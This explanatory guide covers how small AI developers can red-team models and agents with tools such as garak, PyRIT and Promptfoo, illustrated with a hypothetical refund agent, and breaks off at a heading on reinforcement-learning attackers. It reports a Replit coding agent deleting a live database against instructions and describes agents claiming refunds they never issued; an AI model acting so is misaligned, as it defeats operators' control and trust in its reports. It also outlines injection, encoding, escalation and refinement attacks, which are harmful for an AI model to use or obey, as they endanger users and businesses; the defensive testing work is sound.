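# Automated and outsourced red-teaming for AI developers without safety staff

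## What is red-teaming, and what does a small developer lack?

Red-teaming means attacking an AI system to find its failures before an adversary or an accident exposes them. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment, or products built on them. A red-teamer tries to make the system give dangerous advice, leak private data or take an unauthorised action, and records what worked so that the developer can fix the failures.

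Large AI laboratories red-team their models before release. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes their use of subject experts, crowdworkers, and automated methods, including language models, as attackers. Some laboratories also pay outsiders who report flaws after release. A small developer here means a company or group that builds on, fine-tunes or trains AI models but employs no safety specialists. It can download free tools such as garak and PyRIT, or hire a testing firm. How well these can replace specialists depends on what the specialists would have done.

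### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea to computing in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators attack classified systems as an intruder would. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then.

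The meaning of "red-teaming" narrowed as the term moved into AI. A cybersecurity red team may break into a network, enter a building or trick an employee. CSET (2024), a think tank at Georgetown University, reported from the next DEF CON that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for typing inputs into a language model and looking at the outputs. Majumdar and colleagues regret this change, arguing that red-teaming began as a way to question a plan's assumptions and that AI testers now look for flaws in the model while overlooking the system around it. In the interviews in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), practitioners with different training defined the term differently.

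### The parts of a test

In a hypothetical example, a company of five people sells a customer-support agent to online shops. An agent is a model that acts through tools, and this one reads customers' email, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to $100. It is built on an open-weight model, which means anyone can download the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The company fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on its own old support conversations. None of the five has worked in AI safety.

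Any red-team test of this product has a target, an attack, a judge and a report. The target is the model or application under test. The company could test the bare model or the whole agent, with the inbox, order database and refund tool connected, and the results might be very different. The attack is an input, or a series of inputs, meant to cause a failure. A static attack comes from a fixed list written before the test, while an adaptive attacker revises its attempts based on the target's replies or defences.

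The judge decides whether an attack succeeded. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes judges that match words against a list, small classifiers trained for the purpose, and second language models that read the reply. Word lists are cheap and easy to adjust, but they ignore meaning, so a reply that opens with an apology and then grants the refund the attacker wanted can be counted as a refusal. The red-teaming report sets out which attacks worked, and its main figure is usually the attack success rate, the share of attacks (or sometimes of attack goals) that the judge counted as successful. A single success proves little because a model's output varies from run to run, and the organisers at DEF CON 2024 required participants to show that an input was statistically likely to produce the bad output.

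Somebody still has to decide what counts as a failure, and CSET pointed out that automation cannot make that choice for the user. The DEF CON organisers used the model card, a document describing how the model was supposed to behave, and human judges read every submission over the weekend. The five-person company has no such document for its agent. Before it tests anything, it would have to write down that a refund on somebody else's order is a failure and that a curt reply perhaps is not.

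### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and access to the weights

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise. Attackers often hide it in an email, a file or a web page. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a tool that scores job applications. An applicant with no access to the tool hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does.

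People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined "prompt injection", complained that many who used the term were talking about jailbreaking. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that OWASP and MITRE, whose threat catalogues many security teams follow, both file jailbreaking under prompt injection. A small developer who sees "prompt injection: passed" on a report should therefore ask which attacks the tester ran.

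The two also call for different defences. Safety training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but an injected instruction can look harmless: "refund order 4417" is the kind of request the agent is meant to carry out. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that injection may never have a complete fix. A database can keep commands separate from data, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so nothing in it enforces the separation. The remedy is to limit what the model can do. A model that reads email from strangers should not have access to any tool that its owner wouldn't let a stranger use. The refund agent breaks this rule by design, because its job is to issue refunds in response to strangers' email.

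The attacks a tester can try also depend on how much of the system the tester can see. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks partly by the attacker's knowledge of the system. A tester with query access alone can only send inputs and read outputs, while one with the weights can also calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely. Purpura and colleagues note that a few attacks found this way also work on models whose weights the attacker has never seen. The five-person company holds its own weights and can test either way. Its customers see only the replies, but an attacker who guesses which public model the agent is built on can download that model, develop attacks on it and try them on the agent.

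### Three kinds of small developer

The first kind of developer builds an application on a rented model, sending each query to a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It benefits from the provider's safety training and red-teaming, and from any filters and misuse monitoring the provider runs. But the provider tested the model without this developer's instructions, tools and customer records, so those tests don't cover the finished product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap on platforms where businesses assemble agents from templates. The platform cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the model. Guardrails (filters or rules outside the model that block or change inputs, outputs or actions) are often optional modules that the business has to set up.

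A developer that fine-tunes an open-weight model, like the five-person company, inherits the refusals that the original maker trained into the weights, except any that fine-tuning removes. The maker's published test results describe the model before fine-tuning. The developer also doesn't get a provider's filters and monitoring, so it has none unless it installs its own. The original model may also be less safe to begin with. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that open-weight models fared worst in a comparison of how leading models behave as agents.

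The third kind of developer trains a model from scratch and can draw only on what others have published. It controls the training data and could leave out dangerous material, but it has to train the model to refuse requests and do all the testing itself.

### What harmless fine-tuning does to refusals

The middle case is less safe than it looks. Training a well-behaved model on polite, useful examples can make it more willing to help with a crime, though a company has no obvious reason to expect this. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models, using five harmless datasets: three of general or coding instructions with helpful answers, one of school mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions. Most runs were short,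 200 steps on 1,600 examples, and used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The researchers then sent each model 288 harmful requests, and a language model judged whether it complied.

In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, complied with 0.7% of the requests before fine-tuning. It complied with 34% to 59% after LoRA training on the instruction datasets, and with 53.5% to 84.4% after full fine-tuning, which updates every weight. Training on the mathematics and medical data left its compliance rate almost unchanged.

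Despite that last result, a developer with a narrow product can still weaken a model's safety by fine-tuning it. Training on mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in another of the eight models, OLMo-2-13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety loss after LoRA training on the same mathematics dataset in Llama-3.1-8B itself, the model that Cao and colleagues found unharmed. Individual examples also matter. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines when training on harmless requests that a model at first refuses, paired with harmless answers, also makes the model comply with harmful requests. A support team would collect such examples to correct a model that declines ordinary questions.

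When Cao and colleagues repeated runs with the same model and data but a different random seed, the results differed by as much as 26 points, so a test of last month's version is weak evidence about this month's retrained one. They also found that the models' internal states still separated harmful from harmless requests, but the models no longer acted on the difference. The study used only English data and models no larger than 32 billion parameters. No human checked the judge's labels, though a second model agreed with 98.7% of them on the LoRA answers.

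Agents are closer to the refund example. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmless demonstrations of web browsing or coding, then gave them both useful and harmful tasks. Each cell in the table shows the rate before and after fine-tuning.

| Model and training | Useful tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
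|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Some of this happens because training makes the agent more capable. An agent that fails at nearly every task also fails at the harmful ones, and Qwen2.5-7B carried out four times as many harmful tasks after training even though it also refused more of them. The damage is the same either way. Customers can fine-tune GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash through their providers, so a developer who rents a model can also lose its inherited safety this way. All five models are old by now, and none of this research used support email. The five-person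 company can learn what its own training did only by testing the model before and after.

### How little testing developers disclose

A small developer will find few precedents to copy. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 facts about each of 30 widely used or commercially important agents, using public documents up to the end of 2025. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. They could document third-party testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Four agents had a system card (a published safety report) that covered the agent itself as well as its underlying model. According to the project's website, MIT's *The AI Agent Index*, which still carries this 2025 edition, developers disclose safety evaluations of agent behaviour for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents.

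A company may have tested its product without publishing the details. HubSpot's agent builder, for example, had a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into its systems, but Staufer and colleagues found no public record of the method or results. They also gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and fewer than a quarter replied. Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by pointing to the language model underneath. The index covers mostly large or prominent firms and leaves out companies of five people, which are unlikely to disclose more.

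### What could go wrong with the refund agent

The five-person company can at least draw up its own list of failures:

- A customer hides an instruction in an email and the agent refunds an order that does not qualify. The $100 limit applies to each refund, so a hundred such emails could cost a shop $10,000.
- A hidden instruction makes the agent look up other people's orders and send their names and addresses to the attacker.
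- A customer writes, falsely, that the parcel never arrived. This is plain fraud, with no jailbreak or injection in it, and the agent may pay where an experienced clerk would have checked.
- Somebody uses the support address as a free chatbot and gets dangerous instructions under the shop's name, because fine-tuning weakened the refusals.
- The agent refunds the wrong order, refunds the same one twice, or promises a replacement that the shop does not offer.
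- The agent turns away customers with valid claims, which a developer can easily make worse while fixing everything above.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogue 487 publicly disclosed events in *The Agent Incident Registry*. One, a close precedent for the leak by email, is a June 2025 demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on anything in it. They found no record of harm to customers in that case. Mistaken refunds and wrongly rejected claims can happen without an attacker. Of the 92 safety failures in the catalogue that nobody provoked, 87 did real harm. In one of them, in July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a freeze on changes, after repeated instructions to leave it alone. The catalogue includes only publicly disclosed events, so these counts don't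 show how often agents fail.

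## How do the free red-teaming tools work?

The five-person company now has a list of failures to look for, but it still needs attacks to run and a judge to score the replies. Free tools supply both. garak, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, is a scanner with a large stock of ready-made attacks. PyRIT, from Microsoft's internal red team, is more of a toolkit for building attacks. Promptfoo generates attacks to fit a description of the application. Microsoft also offers its cloud customers a hosted red-teaming service that uses PyRIT. The tools differ in where the attacks come from and in how much of the target's behaviour the judge has access to.

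### garak: a stock of ready-made attacks

garak resembles the scanners that network engineers run to find open ports: it tries a long list of known attacks and lists the ones that got through. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* puts the stock at more than 190 probes in version 0.18.0, the current release in early December 2026. The user types one command that names a target and, optionally, the probes to run. The scan then goes through these steps:

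1. A generator connects garak to the target. It can load an open-weight model onto the company's own machine, call a provider's model over the internet, or send requests to the finished agent.
2. A probe sends prompts that aim at one kind of failure. Some probes work through a fixed list, and others use an attacker model that revises its attempts.
3. A buff, if the user switches one on, alters the prompts on the way, for example by translating, paraphrasing or encoding them.
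4. A detector checks each reply for the failure that the probe was after.
5. An evaluator turns the detectors' verdicts into scores.

By default garak collects five replies to every prompt.

The encoding probes, for example, hide a piece of text in a code such as Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols, and prompt the model to decode it. The detector then looks for the decoded text in the reply and counts a match as a failure. NVIDIA's page shows results for two old models. The newer one, ChatGPT, failed on many more of the encodings than a small GPT-3 model did, presumably because it was better at decoding. A more capable model can therefore do worse on a probe, so a developer who upgrades the underlying model can't assume that earlier results still hold.

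Other probes try well-known jailbreaks, hide instructions inside documents, try to extract the developer's instructions to the model, or check whether the model recommends software packages that don't exist. garak runs every active probe unless the user selects some, so it can run irrelevant ones, such as the software-package probe on a support agent. Users can also select probes by their category in an outside catalogue such as OWASP's, where a prompt-injection score may include results from jailbreak probes.

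The most important probe for the refund agent is agent_breaker, which attacks an agent's tools. It is off by default, so an ordinary scan skips it. The user gives it a short file describing the agent's purpose and tools. According to garak's documentation, an attacker model analyzes each tool for weaknesses and writes an attack. If the attack fails, the model uses the earlier attempts and replies to write a better one, which it tries in a fresh conversation. By default, it stops at the first success or after five attempts per tool, so an agent with three tools faces at most fifteen attacks. If the file lists no tools, the probe asks the agent what tools it has. If the agent leaves the refund tool out of its answer, the probe won't attack that tool.

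### Reading garak's scores

For each pair of probe and detector, garak reports an attack success rate, here the share of all replies that the detector counted as failures. This figure can understate how easy a model is to attack. If every prompt in a probe gets a bad reply one time in five, the rate is 20%, but an attacker who sends any one of those prompts a few times will probably succeed.

garak therefore also reports a figure that it calls hit@k: the chance that at least one of k attempts with the same prompt succeeds. If c of the n replies to a prompt were failures, the estimate for that prompt is

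1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k replies, picked at random from the n, are all harmless. With one bad reply in five, hit@1 is 20%, hit@2 is 40% and hit@5 is 100%. garak averages the figure over the prompts in the probe. A small developer should look at the value for five attempts before the plain rate, because retrying an email costs an attacker almost nothing.

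garak's *Reporting* describes two further aids. With at least 30 results, garak adds a 95% confidence interval, which it finds by resampling the results many times. The interval covers the luck of the draw. It covers the detector's mistakes only where somebody has measured them, as the project has begun to do in garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, and otherwise assumes a perfect detector.

The other aid compares the target with a reference set of recently tested models. garak subtracts the set's average pass rate from the target's and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the set's scores spread. If the reference models have an average pass rate of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 points, a target with a 78% pass rate scores +1.2. That would put it in roughly the top 15%, which garak treats as a great result, though the target still failed on 22% of replies. For an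 agent that can spend money, the absolute rate matters more than its rank among other weak models. garak also converts scores to grades from 1 (worst) to 5 and gives each group of probes the grade of its worst member, so averaging doesn't hide a bad result.

### PyRIT: parts for building an attack

Microsoft's red team wrote PyRIT for its own use. The team reports using it heavily in its work on more than 100 generative AI products, according to *PyRIT*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake. The team has used it on the Copilot assistants and on the Phi-3 models before their release. This is good evidence that PyRIT helps specialists, who choose the objectives and interpret the results, but weaker evidence that it would help a company that has none.

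Microsoft's documentation describes PyRIT's parts as interchangeable. A dataset supplies prompts or objectives. Converters change a prompt's form by translating it, rephrasing it, laying it over an image or placing it in a Word document, and a user can stack several. The target receives the resulting prompt. A scorer, PyRIT's word for a judge, determines whether the attack met its objective. It can return a yes or no, a position on a scale or a category, or apply a rule the user has written. Memory stores every prompt, reply and score in a database. The attack component coordinates these parts and selects what to send next.

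In the simplest attack, PyRIT sends one converted prompt and scores the reply. A multi-turn attack is more useful against a support agent, because real customers write back. The company would give an attacker model an objective, such as getting a refund on somebody else's order. The attacker model writes an opening email, the agent replies, and the scorer checks whether the attack met the objective. If it didn't, the attacker model uses the reply and the score to write the next email, and this repeats until the attack succeeds or reaches the turn limit. PyRIT includes ready-made versions of this loop. One, Crescendo, starts with an innocent request and escalates its requests a little each turn. Another, Tree of Attacks, explores several lines of attack and drops the poor ones.

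PyRIT can use things other than language models as targets. For hidden-instruction attacks, the first target can be the place where the attacker plants a document, and the second can be the model that later reads it. The company could use a test mailbox as the first target and its agent as the second. This copies the real route of attack much better than typing the same text into a chat window.

Building such a test takes programming and a clear idea of the threat. Rubinlake describes PyRIT as a toolkit for red-team operators and says that choosing objectives, targets and scorers takes security expertise. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) similarly says that operators have to configure garak and PyRIT and write structured test files for Promptfoo. The paper presents a rival product that takes objectives in plain language, so its authors have a reason to stress the difficulty.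 Microsoft's *PyRIT* has also become easier to start with, and now offers a browser interface and a command-line scanner alongside the programming library. Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* lists ready-made scenarios for harmful content, jailbreaks, data leakage and scams, and one that borrows garak's encoding attacks. A beginner can run those in an afternoon, but none of them includes the company's rule about whose order the agent may refund.

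According to Rubinlake, PyRIT version 1.0.0, released on 24 July 2026, renamed core parts and dropped support for older scripts, so anyone following a tutorial should check its date. Microsoft's page listed version 1.2.1 in early December. Rubinlake also warns that PyRIT's memory database fills up with harmful text and possibly leaked data, so the company should keep it away from its ordinary files.

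### Promptfoo: attacks written from a description

Promptfoo starts from the developer's description of the application, called the purpose. For the refund agent, the purpose might say that it answers customers' email, may look up only the sender's own orders, may refund up to $100 on an order that qualifies, and must never reveal another customer's address. If the developer doesn't write a purpose, Promptfoo can infer one from the application's prompts, but it won't include rules that the founders haven't written down.

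From the purpose, plugins generate attacks of particular kinds. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* counts 157 of them. The list in Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* includes several that match the company's worries:

- Unauthorised data access, where a user asks for a record that belongs to someone else.
- Privilege escalation, where a user tries to trigger a function reserved for staff.
- Indirect prompt injection, such as the hidden instruction in a customer's email.
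- Custom policy, which generates attacks on any rule the developer writes down.

Strategies then change how the attacks reach the target, for example by encoding them or wrapping them in a jailbreak. At the default of five tests per plugin, 20 plugins produce 100 tests. Applying each of the two default jailbreak strategies once to every test, and keeping the originals, would bring the total to about 300. That is far fewer than in a full garak scan, but each test mentions refunds, orders and addresses, so a successful attack is easier to interpret.

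Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes a loop much like PyRIT's. The program on the developer's machine requests an attack from Promptfoo's cloud service, sends it to the target and has a model grade the reply. If the attack fails, the program uses the result to generate a follow-up, and it stops when it finds a weakness or runs out of attempts. A company that handles customer records should find out what data the program sends to the cloud service before connecting a real system. Setup is easy. According to Promptfoo's *Getting started*, the user chooses plugins and strategies on a series of screens and then gets a configuration file to run.

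The developer can also give the model judge examples of passing and failing replies, or write guidance that overrides the standard criteria. The refund agent's developer would need to do this, because a general-purpose judge might count every refund as an unauthorised action. Two Promptfoo scores are therefore comparable only if the judge had the same guidance. A vendor could lower its failure rate by loosening the guidance without changing the product, so a buyer who receives a Promptfoo report should ask to see the configuration file.

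### Microsoft's hosted red-teaming agent

Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent runs PyRIT attacks as a service inside Foundry, the company's platform for building AI applications. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced a public preview that April. The service first covered hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm-related content. It takes a prepared prompt in one of these categories, applies PyRIT strategies to get it past the target's refusals, and has a model score the result. Many of the strategies Microsoft lists disguise the prompt in simple ways, such as Morse code or reversed text, but the list also includes Crescendo and instructions hidden in a tool's output.

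In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) extended the service to agents and added a wizard that needs no code. One of the new tests suits the refund agent well. The service reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and drafts a list of prohibited or high-risk actions, which can include financial transactions. Somebody at the company has to confirm or correct the list before the run starts, and so decides what counts as a failure. A garak scan doesn't require that decision. The service then writes attacks to provoke the listed actions and checks both the agent's replies and the output of its tool calls.

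The five-person company would face two obstacles. According to Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud*, cloud runs only work with models and agents on Microsoft's own platforms, so the company would have to deploy a copy of its agent there. Microsoft also lists as a known limitation that its mock tools can only retrieve invented data and can't imitate a tool's behaviour. The company could therefore mock an order database, but not a refund that changes the customer's balance.

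| Tool | Attacks | Judge | Skill needed | Support for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | Ready-made prompts, plus some adaptive probes | A detector matched to each probe | Command line | One probe attacks tools; off by default, judges from replies |
| PyRIT | Datasets, converters and adaptive conversations | Built-in or custom scorers | Command line for ready-made scans; Python and security knowledge for anything else | Can attack an agent, but does not observe its tool calls |
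| Promptfoo | Written by models from a description of the application | A model, which the developer can instruct | Configuration file and a careful description | Plugins for access control, injection and excessive agency |
| Microsoft's hosted agent | Prepared prompts with PyRIT strategies; attacks generated from the tool list | Models that check replies and tool output | No code, but the target must be on Microsoft's platform | Tests prohibited actions with limited mock tools |

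For a first test, garak is the easiest way to find out whether fine-tuning damaged the model's refusals, and Promptfoo is better for testing the refund rules. PyRIT is worth the effort once the company wants to try a particular attack that the other two can't run.

### Words and actions

A chatbot only produces replies, so a test needs to check only those. An agent also acts, and its account of what it did may be wrong. The refund agent could write "I have refunded your order" without calling the refund tool, or issue the refund and then apologise that it can't help. A judge that reads only the emails would wrongly count the first case as a successful attack and the second as a successful defence.

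*Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, concluded that PyRIT does not itself model an agent's state, its permissions or the execution of its tools. A PyRIT prompt can tell the model that it is now a manager who may approve refunds of $500, and the scorer can record whether the model complies. But that permission exists only in the text of the prompt. PyRIT would give the same score whether the shop's payment system rejected any refund over $100 or had no limit and paid the $500.

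The evaluation came out in June 2026, a few weeks before PyRIT 1.0, so some of its criticisms may be out of date. One was that PyRIT had no official library of attack patterns, but the current scanner comes with scenarios that bundle attacks and datasets. However, Microsoft's page for version 1.2.1 does not mention monitoring of tool calls. PyRIT is not the only tool with this problem. garak's agent_breaker confirms its successes by talking to the agent, and the example of an unauthorised action in Promptfoo's documentation is a reply in which the model says it has signed a contract.

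The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) recommends recording the agent's actual tool calls and comparing them with its written responses. The five-person company can do this easily because it wrote the refund tool. It can make the tool log each request in a test ledger, with the order number, the amount and the email that prompted it. After the scan, a short script can list every refund that broke a rule. A programmer could also write a custom PyRIT scorer that reads the ledger instead of the email, giving the attacker model feedback based on refunds that actually went through.

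### The five-person company's first scan

The company should first scan a copy of the agent that has fake customers, fake orders and a refund tool connected only to a test ledger. Scanning the live agent could trigger thousands of real refunds.

If the company picks garak probes with 5,000 prompts in total and collects five replies to each, the scan makes 25,000 calls to the model. At 500 tokens a call (a token is a word or a fragment of one), that is 12.5 million tokens. Providers charge different prices for tokens read and tokens written, and prices vary widely between models. The table assumes $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, with 300 tokens read and 200 written per call. It also assumes that a model judges every reply, reading 800 tokens (the attack, the reply and its grading instructions) and writing a 50-token verdict.

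| | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 25,000 | 7.5 million | 5 million | $32.50 |
| Model judge | 25,000 | 20 million | 1.25 million | $26.25 |
| Total | 50,000 | 27.5 million | 6.25 million | $58.75 |

With a model at ten times these prices, the total would be about $590. The company runs the target model itself, so it pays for hours on a rented or owned machine instead of tokens. At two replies a second, 25,000 replies take about three and a half hours. Using detectors that match words, which cost almost nothing, would remove most of the cost in the second row.

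The 500-token figure is realistic for the bare model but too low for the whole agent. Before it answers an email, the agent reads its instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the order record, and it may call the model several times. Three calls of 2,000 tokens each would multiply the target's share of the cost by twelve, to $390. Multi-turn attacks also use more tokens because the model rereads the whole conversation at every turn. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, the target processes 27,500 tokens in a ten-turn conversation, compared with 5,000 for ten separate emails, and the attacker model uses additional tokens. A trial with 100 prompts gives a better estimate than these assumptions, and garak includes a utility that counts the characters a run sent and received.

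Staff time will probably cost more than the tokens. If the detectors flag 2% of the replies, someone has to read 500 of them, which takes more than eight hours at a minute each. Microsoft advises users of its hosted service to review results before acting on them, since a model judge can raise false alarms. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests running PyRIT whenever the model, its instructions or its guardrails change. Rubinlake also recommends regular runs but warns against letting a score block a release automatically, because the verdicts vary from run to run. A company that retrains its model every month could follow both recommendations by scanning after each retraining and having one person read the failures.

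The first test should compare the model before and after fine-tuning, using the same probes and settings. If the jailbreak probes succeed on 3% of replies before and 30% after, the company needs no security expertise to see that the model has become easier to jailbreak.

The scan of the full agent is harder to interpret. If a probe that hides instructions in documents sends 200 prompts and gets 1,000 replies, and the detector flags 60 of them, the report would give an attack success rate of 6%. If those 60 replies came from 36 different prompts, hit@5 would be 18%. Many of garak's injection probes count a hit when a phrase chosen by the attacker appears in the reply. The result would therefore show that hidden text can steer the agent's replies, which is reason enough to expect trouble with refunds. It wouldn't show whether any refunds had gone out, to whom, or for how much, so the company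 would have to check its ledger.

A clean result also needs careful reading. The default scan would have left out agent_breaker, and the report would show no failures from those attacks only because garak never ran them. Giskard, which makes another scanner, warns that using the single-turn setting on a conversational agent removes multi-turn jailbreaks from the report and makes the run look clean. Before reading the scores, the company should check which probes ran.

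Garak's standard probes test directly for one of the six failures on the company's list, dangerous instructions under the shop's name, and indirectly for the two that begin with a hidden instruction. Promptfoo's custom policies could cover the customer who lies about a missing parcel, if the company writes down what proof the agent should ask for. These tools mostly simulate dishonest customers, so they are likely to miss cases where the agent gives a refund by mistake or rejects a valid claim. Microsoft lists the same limit for its own service, whose runs include no ordinary users. To catch those failures, the company could take a few hundred old support emails, remove the names, write down the correct outcome for each, and count how often the agent reaches it.

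## How do automated attackers invent new attacks?

Most of garak's probes send prewritten prompts. A fixed list is cheap and easy to repeat, but it becomes less useful over time. Developers train new models to refuse published attacks, and the prompts can also end up in a model's training data by accident. The test then measures little more than whether the model was trained on these prompts.

*AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) tested four public sets of human-written prompts on eight large models released in 2024. None of these sets got harmful answers from any model more than 8% of the time, while the paper's own machine-written set got them 44% to 84% of the time. The comparison favors the machine-written set because it included only the prompts that a classifier had rated most likely to work.

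Machine-written attacks also become less effective over time. In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated attacks with several automated methods and replayed them unchanged on newer models. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which at least one of ten attacks worked.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 93.8% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
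| AutoDAN-Turbo | 86.3% | 24.0% | 4.2% |
| Crescendo | 85.8% | 36.0% | 17.7% |

Better safety training probably explains much of the drop, but a replayed attack also can't adapt to a refusal the way a live attacker can. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) notes that models trained to deflect known attacks remain vulnerable to attackers who change their strategy.

### Propose, send, score, revise

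Nearly every automated attacker runs the same loop as PyRIT's multi-turn attacks: it proposes an attack, sends it, scores the result and revises. The goal is the misbehaviour the attack should cause, such as issuing a refund on somebody else's order.

Attack methods differ mainly in how they revise a failed attempt. If the refund agent replies that the order doesn't belong to the sender, a useful revision would target that check instead of rewording the request.

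### Repeated sampling

The simplest attacker skips the revision and tries again from scratch. For N independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success, which garak's hit@k estimates for a single prompt, is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success. For some goals the chance per attempt is close to zero, so extra attempts help very little.

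*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) used an ordinary Qwen2.5-14B model to attack Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, on 26 harmful goals. In three runs, the first attempt succeeded on at most 4% of the goals, but at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 15% to 23%.

Automated attackers succeed more often when they can learn from their failures than when they start fresh each time. *GPT-Red* (2026) compared an attacker that made each attempt independently with one that could see its earlier attempts and the replies. Both improved with more queries, but the attacker that could see its earlier attempts succeeded more often for the same number of queries.

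### Refinement by a prompted attacker

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), published in 2023, automated this kind of learning by using an ordinary language model as the attacker. PAIR needs no training and no access to the target's weights. Crescendo (2024), which PyRIT includes, applies the same idea across a conversation.

The revision step combines two jobs, explaining why the last attack failed and writing the next one. A later paper, *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026), tested how best to assign them. The researchers, from the University of Illinois and the bank Capital One, attacked agents in simulated telecoms, workflow, customer-relations and coding systems. The judge inspected the state of the simulated system, so an attack didn't count if the agent only claimed to have done something harmful. The table shows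 the share of tasks in which the attack reached its goal.

| Who explains the failure | Who writes the next attack | All tasks | Harmful requests from the user | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model session | Separate attacker | 57.3% | 73.1% | 49.4% |
| Target | Separate attacker | 63.2% | 76.0% | 56.8% |
| Target | Target | 46.2% | 53.7% | 42.8% |

The target explains its own behaviour well because its session still contains its instructions, the tool results and, in some systems, its reasoning. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the success rate of later attacks fell by 6 to 17 percentage points.

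The target is worse than a separate attacker at writing the next attack, partly because it refuses more often. It refused on 47.8% of tasks, compared with 13.9% when a separate attacker did the writing. The target also seems to write weaker attacks. In one setup GPT-5.1 refused only 3.6% of the time, yet success on direct harmful requests fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Using the target as critic with a separate attacker also gave the best results in all four tests with the newer GPT-5.5. However, the gains varied by type of attack, and some types did worse. The paper doesn't state how many attempts each task allowed.

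The five-person company could copy this arrangement. After a failed attack, it would ask the agent, in the same session, what had stopped the attack, and pass the answer to a separate attacker model. Kang and colleagues tested only large commercial models, so the company would have to check whether its own small model can explain failed attacks as well as those models did. The method is useful for finding flaws, but it gives the attacker more information than a dishonest customer would have, so its success rate would overstate how often such customers succeed.

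### Tree search and search for variety

An attacker that follows a single chain of revisions can get stuck on a bad idea. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a 2023 attack included in PyRIT, avoids this by branching. Graph of Attacks with Pruning (GAP), a 2025 successor, links the branches so the attacker can reuse an idea from one branch in another.

Both methods look for one attack that works, while Rainbow Teaming (2024) looks for many different ones. It keeps an archive with a slot for each combination of features, such as the type of harm and the style of attack, and mutates stored attacks to fill empty slots or replace weaker attacks. The resulting collection shows a developer which kinds of attack the target resists.

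Diao and colleagues object that methods like these start from seed prompts and rarely move far from them in meaning. Their system, AutoRed, starts from personas, which are short descriptions of invented people, and has the attacker model write from each persona's point of view. To save queries, they trained a classifier to predict how many of six small models a prompt would break. The attacker then revises prompts with low scores. Because AutoRed chooses its own topics, it suits the maker of a general chatbot better than a company worried about one refund rule.

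### Training an attacker by reinforcement learning

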